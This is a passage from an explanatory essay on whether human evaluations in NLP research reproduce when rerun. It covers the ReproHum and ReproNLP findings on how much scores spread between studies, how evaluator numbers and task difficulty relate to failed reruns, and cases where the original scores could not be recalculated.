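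Scores can shift without changing the ranking. In the readability study, all three averages fell by more than half a point on a five-point scale, but their order stayed the same. Belz and colleagues measure such shifts by the spread of a system's scores across studies as a percentage of their average, with a correction for small samples. They call a spread of up to about 10% good and anything above about 30% poor. By those limits, 8 of the 26 evaluations were good, 13 were in between and 5 were poor.

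Reruns tended to fail when there were few evaluators or the judgement was demanding, and factual correctness had both problems. With seven or more evaluators, the spread was under 23 in all but one case. Comparing outputs directly was somewhat more consistent than rating each alone, with an average spread of 16 against 23. The two worst results came from asking people to count repetitions and contradicted facts. Both are probably rare, which inflates a percentage spread. But the same evaluators counted supported facts quite consistently, so contradictions may be harder to find.

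These patterns don't prove what caused the failures. Studies with many evaluators often used crowdworkers for simple comparisons, so it's hard to separate the effect of having more evaluators from the effect of an easier task. One evaluation with only three evaluators reproduced well on all three criteria. A yes-or-no question doesn't guarantee success either, as the scientific definitions show.

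Practical obstacles limit what reruns can test. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), which reran an evaluation of a translation-error detector, had to drop English-Chinese and keep only English-German because of the availability of skilled annotators. ReproHum's organisers tried to match every detail of the original studies but gave this up as infeasible. They also reasoned that a sound evaluation should survive small changes. That is true, but the effects of a faulty instruction would survive them too. A successful rerun is evidence that the results are reliable, but known-answer items are still needed to test whether they are right.

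Sometimes even the original scores can't be recovered. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) reports that both laboratories working on the fact-checking explanations had the raw responses from the first study. Each recalculated the scores, but their results matched neither the published figures nor each other. If the original team had published its calculation along with the responses, the laboratories could have found out why.
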